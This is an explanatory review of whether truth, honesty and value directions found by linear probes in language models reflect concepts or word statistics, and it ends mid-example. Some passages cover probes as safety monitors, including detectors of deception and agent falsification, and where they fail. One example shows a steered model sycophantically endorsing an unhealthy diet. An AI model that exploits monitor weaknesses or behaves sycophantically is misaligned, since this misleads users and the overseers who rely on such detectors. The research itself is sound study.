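# Do truth, honesty and value directions in language models encode concepts or word statistics?

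## What are truth, honesty and value directions, and how are they found?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation. If the list had only two numbers, one could plot each activation as a point on a map, and a direction would be something like north-east. One can't draw a map with thousands of dimensions, but a direction in the space of activations means much the same thing.

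Some of these directions correspond to properties that people care about. The activations of true statements lie further along a truth direction than those of false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) claim in *The Geometry of Truth* that, at sufficient scale, language models "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements". Other researchers have reported directions that distinguish honest replies from deceptive ones, and directions for values in a loose sense, such as whether a request is harmful or whether an answer is sycophantic (agrees with the user regardless of the merits).

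Companies have a practical interest in these directions because reading one while a model runs takes almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, describes how a technique for diagnosing networks became an active safety monitor. Tens to hundreds of labelled examples can be enough to train such a monitor, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

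### From labelled examples to a direction

The usual instrument is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a way to see what the individual layers of a network contribute. The weights form a direction, and the weighted sum measures how far an activation reaches along it. This is the activation's projection, a single score. (Strictly, one also divides by the direction's length, which changes the units and leaves the ranking alone.)

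There are two common ways to choose the weights. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is the activation, w the list of weights and b an offset. It then adjusts w and b step by step to reduce the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. Difference in means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples, v = μ₊ − μ₋, and needs no step-by-step fitting. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses both methods, with only fifty positive and fifty negative examples.

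An example with invented numbers shows how a direction can be found and used to classify a statement. Suppose two true statements have the activations (3, 4) and (5, 2), and two false ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The true pair averages (4, 3) and the false pair (2, 2), so the difference-in-means direction is (2, 1). An activation's score along this direction is twice its first number plus its second. A fifth statement, with activation (5, 0), scores 10. The point halfway between the two averages scores 8.5, so a probe with its threshold there labels the fifth statement true.

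Logistic regression gives a different result. When the classes separate perfectly, as these do, it converges on the direction that leaves the widest gap between them, which for these four points is (1, 1). The fifth statement then scores 5, below the halfway mark of 5.5, so it is classified as false.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 1), difference in means | Score along (1, 1), logistic regression |
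|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 4) | 10 | 7 |
| True | (5, 2) | 12 | 7 |
| False | (1, 3) | 5 | 4 |
| False | (3, 1) | 7 | 4 |
| Halfway point | (3, 2.5) | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Fifth statement | (5, 0) | 10 | 5 |

Both probes classify the four training examples correctly. Marks and Tegmark argue for difference in means in cases like this. Each class in the example spreads out along a line from upper left to lower right, and logistic regression picks a direction perpendicular to that line so that the spread doesn't affect the scores. If truth lay along (2, 1) and the spread came from an unrelated property, logistic regression would classify well but miss the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also prove that, for normally distributed classes with the same spread, correcting the difference in means for that spread gives the logistic regression direction.

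### Adding a direction, and taking it away

Researchers can also use a direction to change what a model does. A steering vector is a direction v that they add to the model's activations while it produces text, usually after multiplying it by a strength α, so that an activation x becomes x + αv. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. In the example, adding (2, 1) to the false statement at (1, 3) moves it to (3, 4), the position of a true statement.

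Removing a direction means subtracting from each activation the part that lies along it. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a basic operation. In symbols, x becomes x − (x·v/‖v‖²)v, where ‖v‖² is the squared length of v, which is 5 for (2, 1). The fifth statement had a score of 10, so subtracting (10/5) × (2, 1) = (4, 2) gives (1, −2), whose score is 0. The statements at (3, 4) and (1, 3), one true and one false, both move to (−1, 2), and the other two also coincide, so nothing is left to distinguish true from false. Real data are messier, but Marks and Tegmark restate a theorem of Belrose and colleagues (2023) that covers them: once the two classes have equal averages, the best linear predictor of the label gives the same output for every input.

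### Measuring how well a probe sorts

Most reports grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In the example, the true statements score 10 and 12 along (2, 1) and the false ones score 5 and 7. All four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the first true statement had scored 6, one of the four pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would be 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value of 0 means that the probe ranks every pair backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports values near 0 for early-layer probes trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones.

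AUROC is a poor measure of how well a monitor performs when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and measured an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when its threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to 1%.

### The original claim about truth

By 2023 several groups had trained probes for truth. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for directions associated with factually correct statements and shifted activations along them to make a model's answers more truthful. But these results were disputed. Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that one earlier set of probes failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that those probes were detecting something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

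Marks and Tegmark tried to settle the matter with very simple sentences. They took truth to mean factual correctness and wrote statements to fixed templates: 1,496 of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", 354 on what a Spanish word means in English, and 1,980 on which of two numbers is larger. They added negated versions, "smaller than" versions, and sentences that joined two city statements with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they used more varied collections of statements from other researchers. They chose the false countries so that each country appeared as often in false city statements as in true ones, and an ending such as "China" would not reveal whether a statement was true.

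To choose which activations to study, they ran a model on a prompt that ended with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and saved its activations. They then ran it on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", which made the statement false, and swapped in the saved activations one at a time. Some swaps moved the model's prediction from FALSE towards TRUE, including those over the statement's last word and its full stop, where a summary of the whole sentence could plausibly be stored. They took their activations from there. They used LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B in the first version of the paper, and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models in the final one.

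Marks and Tegmark first plotted the models' representations of true and false statements using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which data vary most without using the true/false labels. On the two leading axes, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the 13B and 70B models. However, the direction that separated them sometimes differed between datasets. In a middle layer of the 13B model, the direction separating true from false city statements was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons in the 13B model, but in a common direction in the 70B model. In the 7B model, these comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. Marks and Tegmark inferred that larger models represent more abstract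 properties. This is a reasonable reading of the plots, but three model sizes from one family are limited evidence for it.

The transfer experiments were a harder test. A probe trained only on number comparisons scored above 95% on the Spanish translations in both larger models, with every training method, even though the two kinds of sentence share almost no vocabulary. Adding opposites to the training data (negations, or "smaller than" alongside "larger than") improved transfer further.

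Finally they intervened. They showed the model a few Spanish translations with the labels TRUE or FALSE, then a new one without a label, and added the truth direction to its activations if the statement was false, or subtracted it if the statement was true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement TRUE with as much confidence as a genuine true one, or the reverse. In the first version of the paper, the best of these interventions took LLaMA-13B from an average of 77% on TRUE to 92% on FALSE, Marks and Tegmark report. The final version gives these figures:

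| Training data for the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

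The lower half of the table shows results from a check on whether truth probes might be detecting likely text rather than truth. Language models estimate which text is likely, and true sentences are often likely. The correlation between truth and the log probability that the 70B model gave each sentence was 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish translations. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, since the model still rates France as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These likelihood probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood diverge.

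That result suggests that the truth probes don't classify by likelihood alone. The evidence from the interventions is less clear. A likelihood direction found by difference in means moved the 13B model most of the way from false to true (0.70), even though it classified truth poorly. All the interventions in the table used Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may explain the effect, which they list among their open questions.

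Marks and Tegmark also noted that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". The first version of their paper gave three possible explanations for why true and false statements separate cleanly within each dataset, but along axes that sometimes differ between datasets. A model might have no truth direction, only directions for things that sometimes correlate with truth, such as the association between a city and its country. It might have separate truth directions for different types of statement. Or it might have one truth direction alongside other features whose correlation with truth changes from dataset to dataset. Marks and Tegmark favoured the third explanation, because a substitute for truth would have to correlate with it across all their datasets and also drive the model's answers, but they acknowledged that "uncertainty remains".

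Researchers still use this method. *Social Priors* (October 2026) fitted one truth direction to city statements, Spanish translations and their negations in Qwen3-32B, and found an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on held-out statements in 15 models.

### Honesty, harmfulness and sycophancy

Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts what it believes, correct or not. To find an honesty direction, they gave a model true statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and compared the activations. The resulting direction separated the two conditions with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. They found a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B in much the same way, using 64 harmful instructions from a safety benchmark and 64 benign ones from a collection of chat logs, and accuracy again exceeded 90%.

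Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a sycophancy vector in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They paired each multiple-choice question with its sycophantic answer and with the opposite answer, then averaged the differences in activation at the answer letter. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B replied with enthusiasm if they added the vector and advised a balanced diet if they subtracted it. Their plots showed that activations always separate by the answer letter, "A" or "B", whatever behaviour the question is about, while separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) guards against differences caused by the answer token by ending both members of a pair with the same one.

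### What the directions leave open

The answer letters are easy to spot, but other properties that accompany a concept may be less visible. The harmful and benign instructions came from different sources, so they probably differ in style and topic as well as in harm. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) names likelihood, agreement with a persona (the character a model adopts) and compliance with instructions as possible stand-ins for truth. Such a property is called a confounder if it accompanies the concept in the probe's training data and could explain the probe's success. Later work has found that truth probes fail in some settings, including sycophantic lying (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026).

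However, a model trained on text could learn more than the text states. A latent variable is a property that never appears in the data but that a predictor can infer and use, such as whether a document's author is reliable. Truth could be a latent variable too. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which separating true from false helps a model predict the text that follows.

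"The city of Paris is in France" is true, and it also contains two names that often appear together in writing. A direction that separates this sentence from "The city of Paris is in Japan" might be responding to truth, to the familiar pairing of names, or to some other pattern in the text that correlates with truth in the examples. Which of these it responds to is a separate question from what a model would have to do to count as representing the concept of truth.

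## How do word vectors come out of counts of which words occur together?

A word vector (or word embedding) is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that stands for a word wherever it occurs, unlike an activation, which changes with the surrounding text. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) proves that the training objective for word vectors is to reproduce counts of which words occur near each other, such as how often "Paris" occurs near "France". The interpretation of truth and honesty directions as word statistics starts from this proof.

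### Words and the company they keep

Word vectors are based on an idea that the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954, that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. Simple counting is enough to apply it. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (Kenyon-Dean, 2019) describes a system from 1996 that gave each word a long vector recording how many times it occurred with every other word. Out of 70,000 words, the three with vectors nearest to that of "cardboard" were "plastic", "rubber" and "glass".

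Vectors with tens of thousands of entries are awkward to use. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that learns short vectors from running text. Its best-known training method is skip-gram with negative sampling, which pairs each word in the text with its neighbours, called its contexts. For every real pair, the program makes k fake ones by keeping the word and drawing contexts at random, choosing common ones more often. Training adjusts the vectors to distinguish real pairs from fake ones as well as possible.

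Each word has one vector, w, for when it appears as a word and another, c, for when it appears as a context. The program, which is never given the meaning of any word, scores a pair by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives the dot product w·c. It then uses the logistic function, σ(w·c) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·c)), to convert this score to a probability that the pair is real.

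### What the training aims at

Levy and Goldberg asked which dot products would be best for this task. For a word w and a context c, let x be their dot product, #(w,c) the number of real pairs that join them, #(w) the number of real pairs containing w, #(c) the number containing c, and |D| the total number of real pairs.

The number of real pairs is n = #(w,c). For the fakes, the word's #(w) real pairs bring k fakes each, and a fraction #(c)/|D| of those will happen to have this context. On average that makes m = k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| fakes. The part of the training objective that concerns this word and context is then

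n log σ(x) + m log σ(−x),

the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is "real" n times and "fake" m times. Raising x increases the first term at the rate n·σ(−x) and reduces the second at the rate m·σ(x). The objective is highest where the two rates balance:

n·σ(−x) − m·σ(x) = 0.

Because σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, this means that e^x = n/m. Taking logarithms and writing out n and m gives the result:

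w·c = log( #(w,c)·|D| / (#(w)·#(c)) ) − log k.

(Levy and Goldberg go through a quadratic equation in e^x. Its other root is −1, which e^x can never equal.)

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the word and the context, which Church and Hanks brought into language processing in 1990 as a measure of association. If the word and the context were independent, they would occur together about #(w)·#(c)/|D| times. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of their actual count to this expected count. It is zero for independent words, positive for words that occur together more often than expected, and negative for words that occur together less often. Kenyon-Dean gives "costa" and "rica" as an example of a pair with high PMI. The second term, log k, is the same for every pair, so the result is usually written w·c = PMI(w,c) − log k.

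These values can be arranged in a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Skip-gram training fits a short vector to each row and each column so that the dot product of a row's vector and a column's vector reproduces the value in the cell where they meet. This is matrix factorization, which Levy and Goldberg call implicit because the program never builds the table.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that a larger k also gives a better estimate of the average that the derivation takes over all contexts, because the program estimates it from k random ones. Levy and Goldberg replied that making more passes through the text with k kept at 1 had a negligible effect compared with changing k.

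### Four words and two contexts

A small example with invented counts shows how this can produce something like an honesty direction. Suppose the words "honest", "loyal", "liar" and "cheat" each occur 40 times, always next to either "trust" or "betray".

| Word | Times with "trust" | Times with "betray" | PMI with "trust" | PMI with "betray" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 30 | 10 | 0.405 | −0.693 |
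| loyal | 30 | 10 | 0.405 | −0.693 |
| liar | 10 | 30 | −0.693 | 0.405 |
| cheat | 10 | 30 | −0.693 | 0.405 |

Each word occurs in 40 of the 160 pairs and each context in 80, so if words and contexts were independent, every cell would contain 40 × 80/160 = 20 pairs. The PMI of "honest" and "trust" is therefore log(30/20) = 0.405, and that of "honest" and "betray" is log(10/20) = −0.693. The training task leads to the same numbers. With k = 1, "honest" and "trust" appear as a real pair 30 times and as a fake pair about 20 times, so the best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 30/50 = 0.6, which is σ(0.405).

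To factorize the PMI table, one can use the singular value decomposition (SVD). It splits a table into layers, each consisting of a pattern across the rows, a pattern across the columns and a strength, called the singular value. This table has two layers, with singular values of about 1.55 and 0.41. In the stronger layer, "honest" and "loyal" have one sign and "liar" and "cheat" the other. In the weaker layer all four words have the same value. Sharing each layer's strength equally between words and contexts gives these vectors:

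| Words or contexts | Vector |
|---|---|
| honest, loyal | (0.623, 0.319) |
| liar, cheat | (−0.623, 0.319) |
| trust | (0.881, −0.451) |
| betray | (−0.881, −0.451) |

The dot product of "honest" and "trust" is 0.623 × 0.881 − 0.319 × 0.451 = 0.405, which matches the table. The difference in means between the two honest words and the two dishonest ones is about (1.25, 0), which lies exactly along the first axis, and a probe using it would sort the four words perfectly. The axis exists because honest and dishonest words occur with different words, and nobody defined honesty or labelled a word as honest to produce it.

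Real text may not separate opposites this clearly. Kenyon-Dean notes that opposites such as "east" and "west" often appear in very similar contexts. If each of the four words had occurred 20 times with "trust" and 20 times with "betray", every PMI would be zero and there would be no axis. We would have to measure the vectors of real words to learn whether they contain moral axes like this one.

The ranking of the axes also depends on k. Setting k = 5 subtracts log 5 = 1.609 from every cell, which raises the strength of the layer on which the four words agree to 4.96 and leaves the honest–dishonest layer in second place at 1.55.

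### Short vectors and missing pairs

The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others. That is possible only if the vectors are long enough to reconstruct the whole table, and in practice they never are. Levy and Goldberg's table had 189,533 rows and as many columns, while their longest vectors had 1,000 entries.

With shorter vectors, the dot products can only approximate the table's values. Suppose each word and context in the example gets a single number. The SVD weights all cells equally, so every dot product is either 0.549 or −0.549, and each is off by 0.144. Skip-gram's objective gives more weight to pairs that occur more often, so it would produce 0.511 and −0.511, which are off by 0.105 for the pairs that occur 30 times and by 0.182 for those that occur 10 times. Real training also produces a weighted approximation.

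In any text, most pairs of words never occur together. Their count is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so their PMI is minus infinity too. Skip-gram can still train on these pairs. They appear only as fakes, so the objective keeps improving slightly as their dot product falls, and training stops while the dot product is still finite. An SVD cannot be computed for a table with infinite entries.

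One common remedy is to put zero in the empty cells, but Levy and Goldberg point out that this is inconsistent, because two common words that occur together just once get a negative value, while two that never occur together get zero, which is higher. They preferred to replace every negative value with zero too, which gives positive PMI. They argue that people easily think of things that go together, like Canada and snow, and rarely of things that don't, like Canada and desert. But replacing the negative values discards information. In the four-word example, it makes the two singular values equal, at 0.573, so the honest–dishonest axis is no longer the strongest, though two-number vectors would still separate the words.

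*Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (Dey, Singer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons a word pair may be missing from the counts. The language may rule the pair out, in which case minus infinity is the correct PMI, or the text may have been too short to include it, in which case the true PMI is finite. The paper concentrates on the second case and uses a version of the SVD that estimates the missing values. In simulations, this method recovered the true PMI about as accurately as word2vec, and more accurately than replacing negative values with zero.

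Levy and Goldberg used 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia to measure how close vectors with few dimensions come to the exact solution. The table shows how far, in percent, each method's objective was from its best possible value. They applied SVD to PMI − log k, with negative values replaced by zero.

| Fake pairs per real pair | SVD, 100 entries | SVD, 500 | SVD, 1,000 | Skip-gram, 100 entries | Skip-gram, 500 | Skip-gram, 1,000 |
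|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 26.1% | 25.2% | 24.2% | 31.4% | 29.4% | 7.40% |
| k = 5 | 95.8% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 39.3% | 36.0% | 7.13% |
| k = 15 | 266% | 266% | 265% | 7.80% | 6.37% | 5.97% |

With 1,000 entries, skip-gram came within 8% of the optimum for every k. The SVD was slightly closer at k = 1 with 500 entries or fewer, but longer vectors hardly helped it, and it became much worse as k rose. Levy and Goldberg suspect that the growing number of zeros pulls it towards a table of nothing but zeros. (In the four-word example, k = 5 would already turn every cell into a zero.)

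*A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (Fan, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the dot products rose by about 0.71 for each unit of PMI, where the exact result requires a rise of 1. The vectors had 100 entries and were trained on about a million words. The estimate is rough, because the standard error was 0.13 and the test covered only about twenty word pairs.

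How well a method fit the objective did not reliably predict how useful its vectors were. Levy and Goldberg tested the methods on word similarity, which checks whether vectors rank pairs of words as people do, and on analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to what?". The SVD did slightly better than skip-gram on similarity but worse on analogies. Its best score was 44.8% on 7,118 grammatical analogies, against 62.7% for skip-gram, and 56.7% on a mixed set, against 61.9%. They conjecture that grammatical analogies depend on very common words such as "the" and "had", which skip-gram weights more heavily.

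The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that the derivation looks at one pair at a time and leaves out the weights. Kenyon-Dean similarly objects that Levy and Goldberg found the target of the factorization but not the loss function that goes with it. Kenyon-Dean's thesis supplies one, with the proofs credited to Edward Newell. It builds the vectors' limited number of dimensions into the problem and writes the total loss as a sum over pairs. Each pair's loss depends only on its dot product and is lowest when the dot product equals a slight variant of PMI. The same holds for GloVe, word2vec's main rival. So PMI remains the target for each pair however many dimensions the vectors have, although vectors with few dimensions can't match every target at once.

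### Which patterns a short vector keeps

This leaves open what short vectors keep from the table and what they lose. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer the question for a close approximation of word2vec. They replace the logarithms in the objective by the simplest curve that matches them near zero, a parabola. For a pair that turns up n times as real and m times as fake, the best dot product is then

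2(n − m)/(n + m)

instead of log(n/m). With k = 1, the two are close for moderate values. In the four-word example the new formula gives 0.400 and −0.667, where PMI was 0.405 and −0.693. But a pair that never occurs now gets −2, not minus infinity. A table of these values, which Karkada and colleagues call M*, has no infinite cells and needs no repairs.

Karkada and colleagues simplify further by using the same vector for a word and for its role as a context, and by weighting the pairs so that errors in all cells count equally. They argue that this weighting resembles word2vec's practice of skipping many occurrences of very common words. Under these conditions they prove that the best vectors with d entries consist of the top d eigenvectors of M*. Each eigenvector gives every word in the vocabulary one score, like the honest–dishonest layer in the example, and the top ones account for most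 of the table. They also derive that training, starting from very small random vectors, learns the eigenvectors one after another, strongest first. They don't claim a complete proof of this, but the predicted course of training matched what they saw.

They checked the theory on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 entries per vector.

| Method | Analogies answered correctly | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
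|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.698 |
| Approximated word2vec | 65.1% | 0.682 |
| Factorizing M* directly | 66.3% | 0.683 |
| Factorizing positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.690 |
| Factorizing PMI | 8.4% | 0.221 |

Factorizing M* uses only co-occurrence counts and a standard matrix routine, with no neural network or training, and it nearly matches word2vec. Factorizing PMI fails because its very large negative values for rare pairs use up most of the vectors' capacity. These results support the counting account more strongly than the 2014 proof alone, since they concern vectors of a length that people use in practice.

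The strongest patterns were topics. The words closest to the first were names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", which fits Wikipedia's many biographies. The second was about government and the third about geography, while the hundredth had no recognisable theme. Which patterns are strongest therefore depends on what the text is mostly about, and an honesty axis would be among them only if honesty affected which words occur together more than most other things do.

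The direction for a concept usually combines several eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues took pairs of words that differ in the same way, such as "went" and "going", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The differences had a common part, concentrated in a handful of strong eigenvectors, and the rest looked like random noise. As they added dimensions to the vectors, they at first captured more of the common part, but later added mostly noise. Analogies worked best for the kinds of pair in which the common part was strongest.

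### Why differences between words line up

The common part is why the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They treat a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine, and assume that each attribute independently affects which other words occur near that word.

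Suppose, for instance, that two words occur together 1.5 times as often as chance if they agree on royalty and 0.5 times as often if they don't. (The four-word example has the same two factors, with honesty in the place of royalty.) Let the factors for gender be 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each attribute contributes its own term. Subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" cancels the gender terms and leaves only royalty, and the same happens with "queen" and "woman":

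| Difference between rows | Column "king" | Column "queen" | Column "man" | Column "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI, king − man | 1.10 | 1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| PMI, queen − woman | 1.10 | 1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Plain ratio, king − man | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Plain ratio, queen − woman | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

With PMI the two differences are identical, so royalty has the same direction whichever pair of words one uses to find it. Korchinski and colleagues prove that this holds exactly in their model, however strong or weak the attributes are, and that a vocabulary built from d attributes needs vectors with only about d entries. Without the logarithm in PMI, analogies are nearly perfect only if all the attributes have weak and similar effects and the vectors have at most d + 1 entries. On Wikipedia, too, the logarithmic table gave better analogies than the plain one.

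The structure doesn't depend on the two words of a pair occurring together. Earlier experiments removed every direct pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart from the text, and "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" still formed an analogy. In the model, eight attributes make 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 cells. The analogy survives there because removing the pairs that differ only in gender changes one cell in each row, 256 in all, and the other cells keep the pattern. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on counts from Wikipedia and found little loss. In a version of the model with twelve attributes, they deleted 85% of the words and added noise to the remaining counts, and the analogies still held.

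The gender direction in these vectors reflects how an attribute changes a word's relations with the whole vocabulary. It doesn't depend on particular word pairings, since one can delete those without losing it. In the model, attributes such as "feminine" are latent variables that explain which words occur together. A direction can therefore come from co-occurrence counts and still correspond to a real feature of what words mean.

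Korchinski and colleagues name two cases where this simplified model fails. A word like "bank" has several meanings, and its counts combine the contexts of all of them. Attributes can also form hierarchies, and then they aren't independent. For example, only an animal can be a dog. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses the second case by placing words on a tree of categories and assuming that the co-occurrence of two words depends on their distance on the tree. In real counts, the average value in M* was positive for words close together on the tree and fell quickly towards zero with distance.

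Some properties, such as time of year, have more than two values. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) consider words for months, years and places, whose co-occurrence depends mainly on how far apart they are in time or space. They prove that this makes the vectors for the twelve months form a loop. The loop persists even without the sentences that mention two months together, because the time of year also affects the use of many other words. They find similar shapes inside large language models, although the proofs cover only word vectors.

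## Does the counting account carry over from word vectors to language models?

A language model ends with a step that looks much like word2vec. By the last layer, it has turned the text so far into a single activation, the context vector h. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector w with the same number of dimensions. The model scores each token as the next one by the dot product w·h. It then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

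A language model's logits can be arranged in a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. The last layer computes this table as the product of token vectors and context vectors, so it is a matrix factorization by construction. The main difference from word2vec is that the context is all the preceding tokens, possibly thousands, instead of one neighbouring word.

### What next-token training aims at

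Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, work out what this table looks like after very long training. They list the distinct contexts in the training text and record how often each token follows each one. A real network computes h from the tokens of the context, but they make a large simplification and let each h take whatever value reduces the training loss, just as each word in word2vec has its own freely adjustable vector. They also assume that the vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens.

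Under these assumptions they prove that the table of logits approaches a sum of two parts:

L ≈ L_in + R·L_mm,

where R grows without limit as training continues. L_in sets the probabilities among the tokens that do follow a context. For any two of them, the difference between their logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. L_mm separates the tokens that follow a context at least once from those that never do, and it ignores how often they follow. As R grows, L_mm dominates, and contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up with vectors that point in the same direction.

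Levy and Goldberg's derivation has no counterpart to L_mm because they looked for the point where the training objective stops improving, and no such point exists for a pair that never occurs. Zhao and colleagues instead worked out the direction the vectors take as they keep growing.

A small example with invented frequencies shows both parts. Its sentence template, "The organism that ... is ...", comes from *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025). Each cell gives the frequency of the next token and, in brackets, its logit when R is 10.

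| Next token | "grows roots" | "has green leaves" | "eats meat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tulip | 75% (5.55) | 25% (4.45) | 0% (−5.00) |
| oak | 25% (4.45) | 75% (5.55) | 0% (−5.00) |
| wolf | 0% (−5.00) | 0% (−5.00) | 50% (5.00) |
| shark | 0% (−5.00) | 0% (−5.00) | 50% (5.00) |

L_mm contributes 5 or −5 to every cell, and L_in adds or subtracts 0.55 where the frequencies are unequal. The first two contexts have opposite frequencies for "tulip" and "oak", yet their columns are nearly parallel (cosine 0.988). The main direction in the table separates plants from animals, and it comes entirely from which words can follow which contexts.

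Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the SVD to split tables like this one into layers, and call each layer a concept. In their artificial data, the strongest layer separated plants from animals, and the second helped to separate mammals from other animals. They prove that, in a version of training with squared errors, the model learns stronger layers first. In real text, using 1,000 tokens and 10,000 short contexts from children's stories or Wikipedia, single layers had no recognisable meaning, but combinations of the top five to seven layers picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months.

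The theory has done well in small tests. Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer (the network design behind most language models) on simplified children's stories with about 400 distinct contexts, and its vectors were arranged much as the theory predicted. But this model had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and vectors with 128 entries. Large models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens and vectors with only a few thousand entries, so they violate the theory's assumption about the number of entries. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also list fitting transformers into the framework as an open challenge.

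### Low rank beyond the next token

The rank of a table is the number of SVD layers needed to rebuild it exactly. A table of next-token logits always has low rank compared with its size, even in a model that has learned nothing, because the context vectors are short. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) therefore built a larger table in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. The last layer does not force this table to have low rank. Each row is a "history", the beginning of a text. Each column combines a "future", a passage placed after the history, with a token that might come next. Each cell holds the logit that the model gives to this token after reading both passages.

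They took up to 10,000 histories and futures from Wikipedia and found that the i-th singular value fell roughly as i^−α. The squared error left after r layers is the sum of the remaining squared singular values, which fall roughly as i^−2α. This sum stays finite as the table grows only if α is above 0.5, and then a fixed number of layers gives a chosen accuracy for a table of any size. Below 0.5, the number of layers has to grow with the table. The exponent was 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model, and 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1b. The low-rank structure appeared early in training, so the model acquires it from text.

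The low-rank approximation is rough, however. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), the average error for OLMo2-1b scaled as the rank to the power −0.1, so raising the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by only about 37%.

Low rank also doesn't imply that a model relies on counts of word pairs. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank d exactly when a state of d numbers is enough to produce its predictions, with each new token multiplying the state by a matrix. Such a state can follow a rule. Suppose that every text consists of three digits and that the first two are random. If they match, the third is 0 with a probability of 90%, and if they differ, it is 1 with a probability of 90%. Any two of the three digits then occur together exactly as often as chance, so every PMI is zero and word2vec would have nothing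 to learn. But the larger table of logits (shifted to average zero) looks like this:

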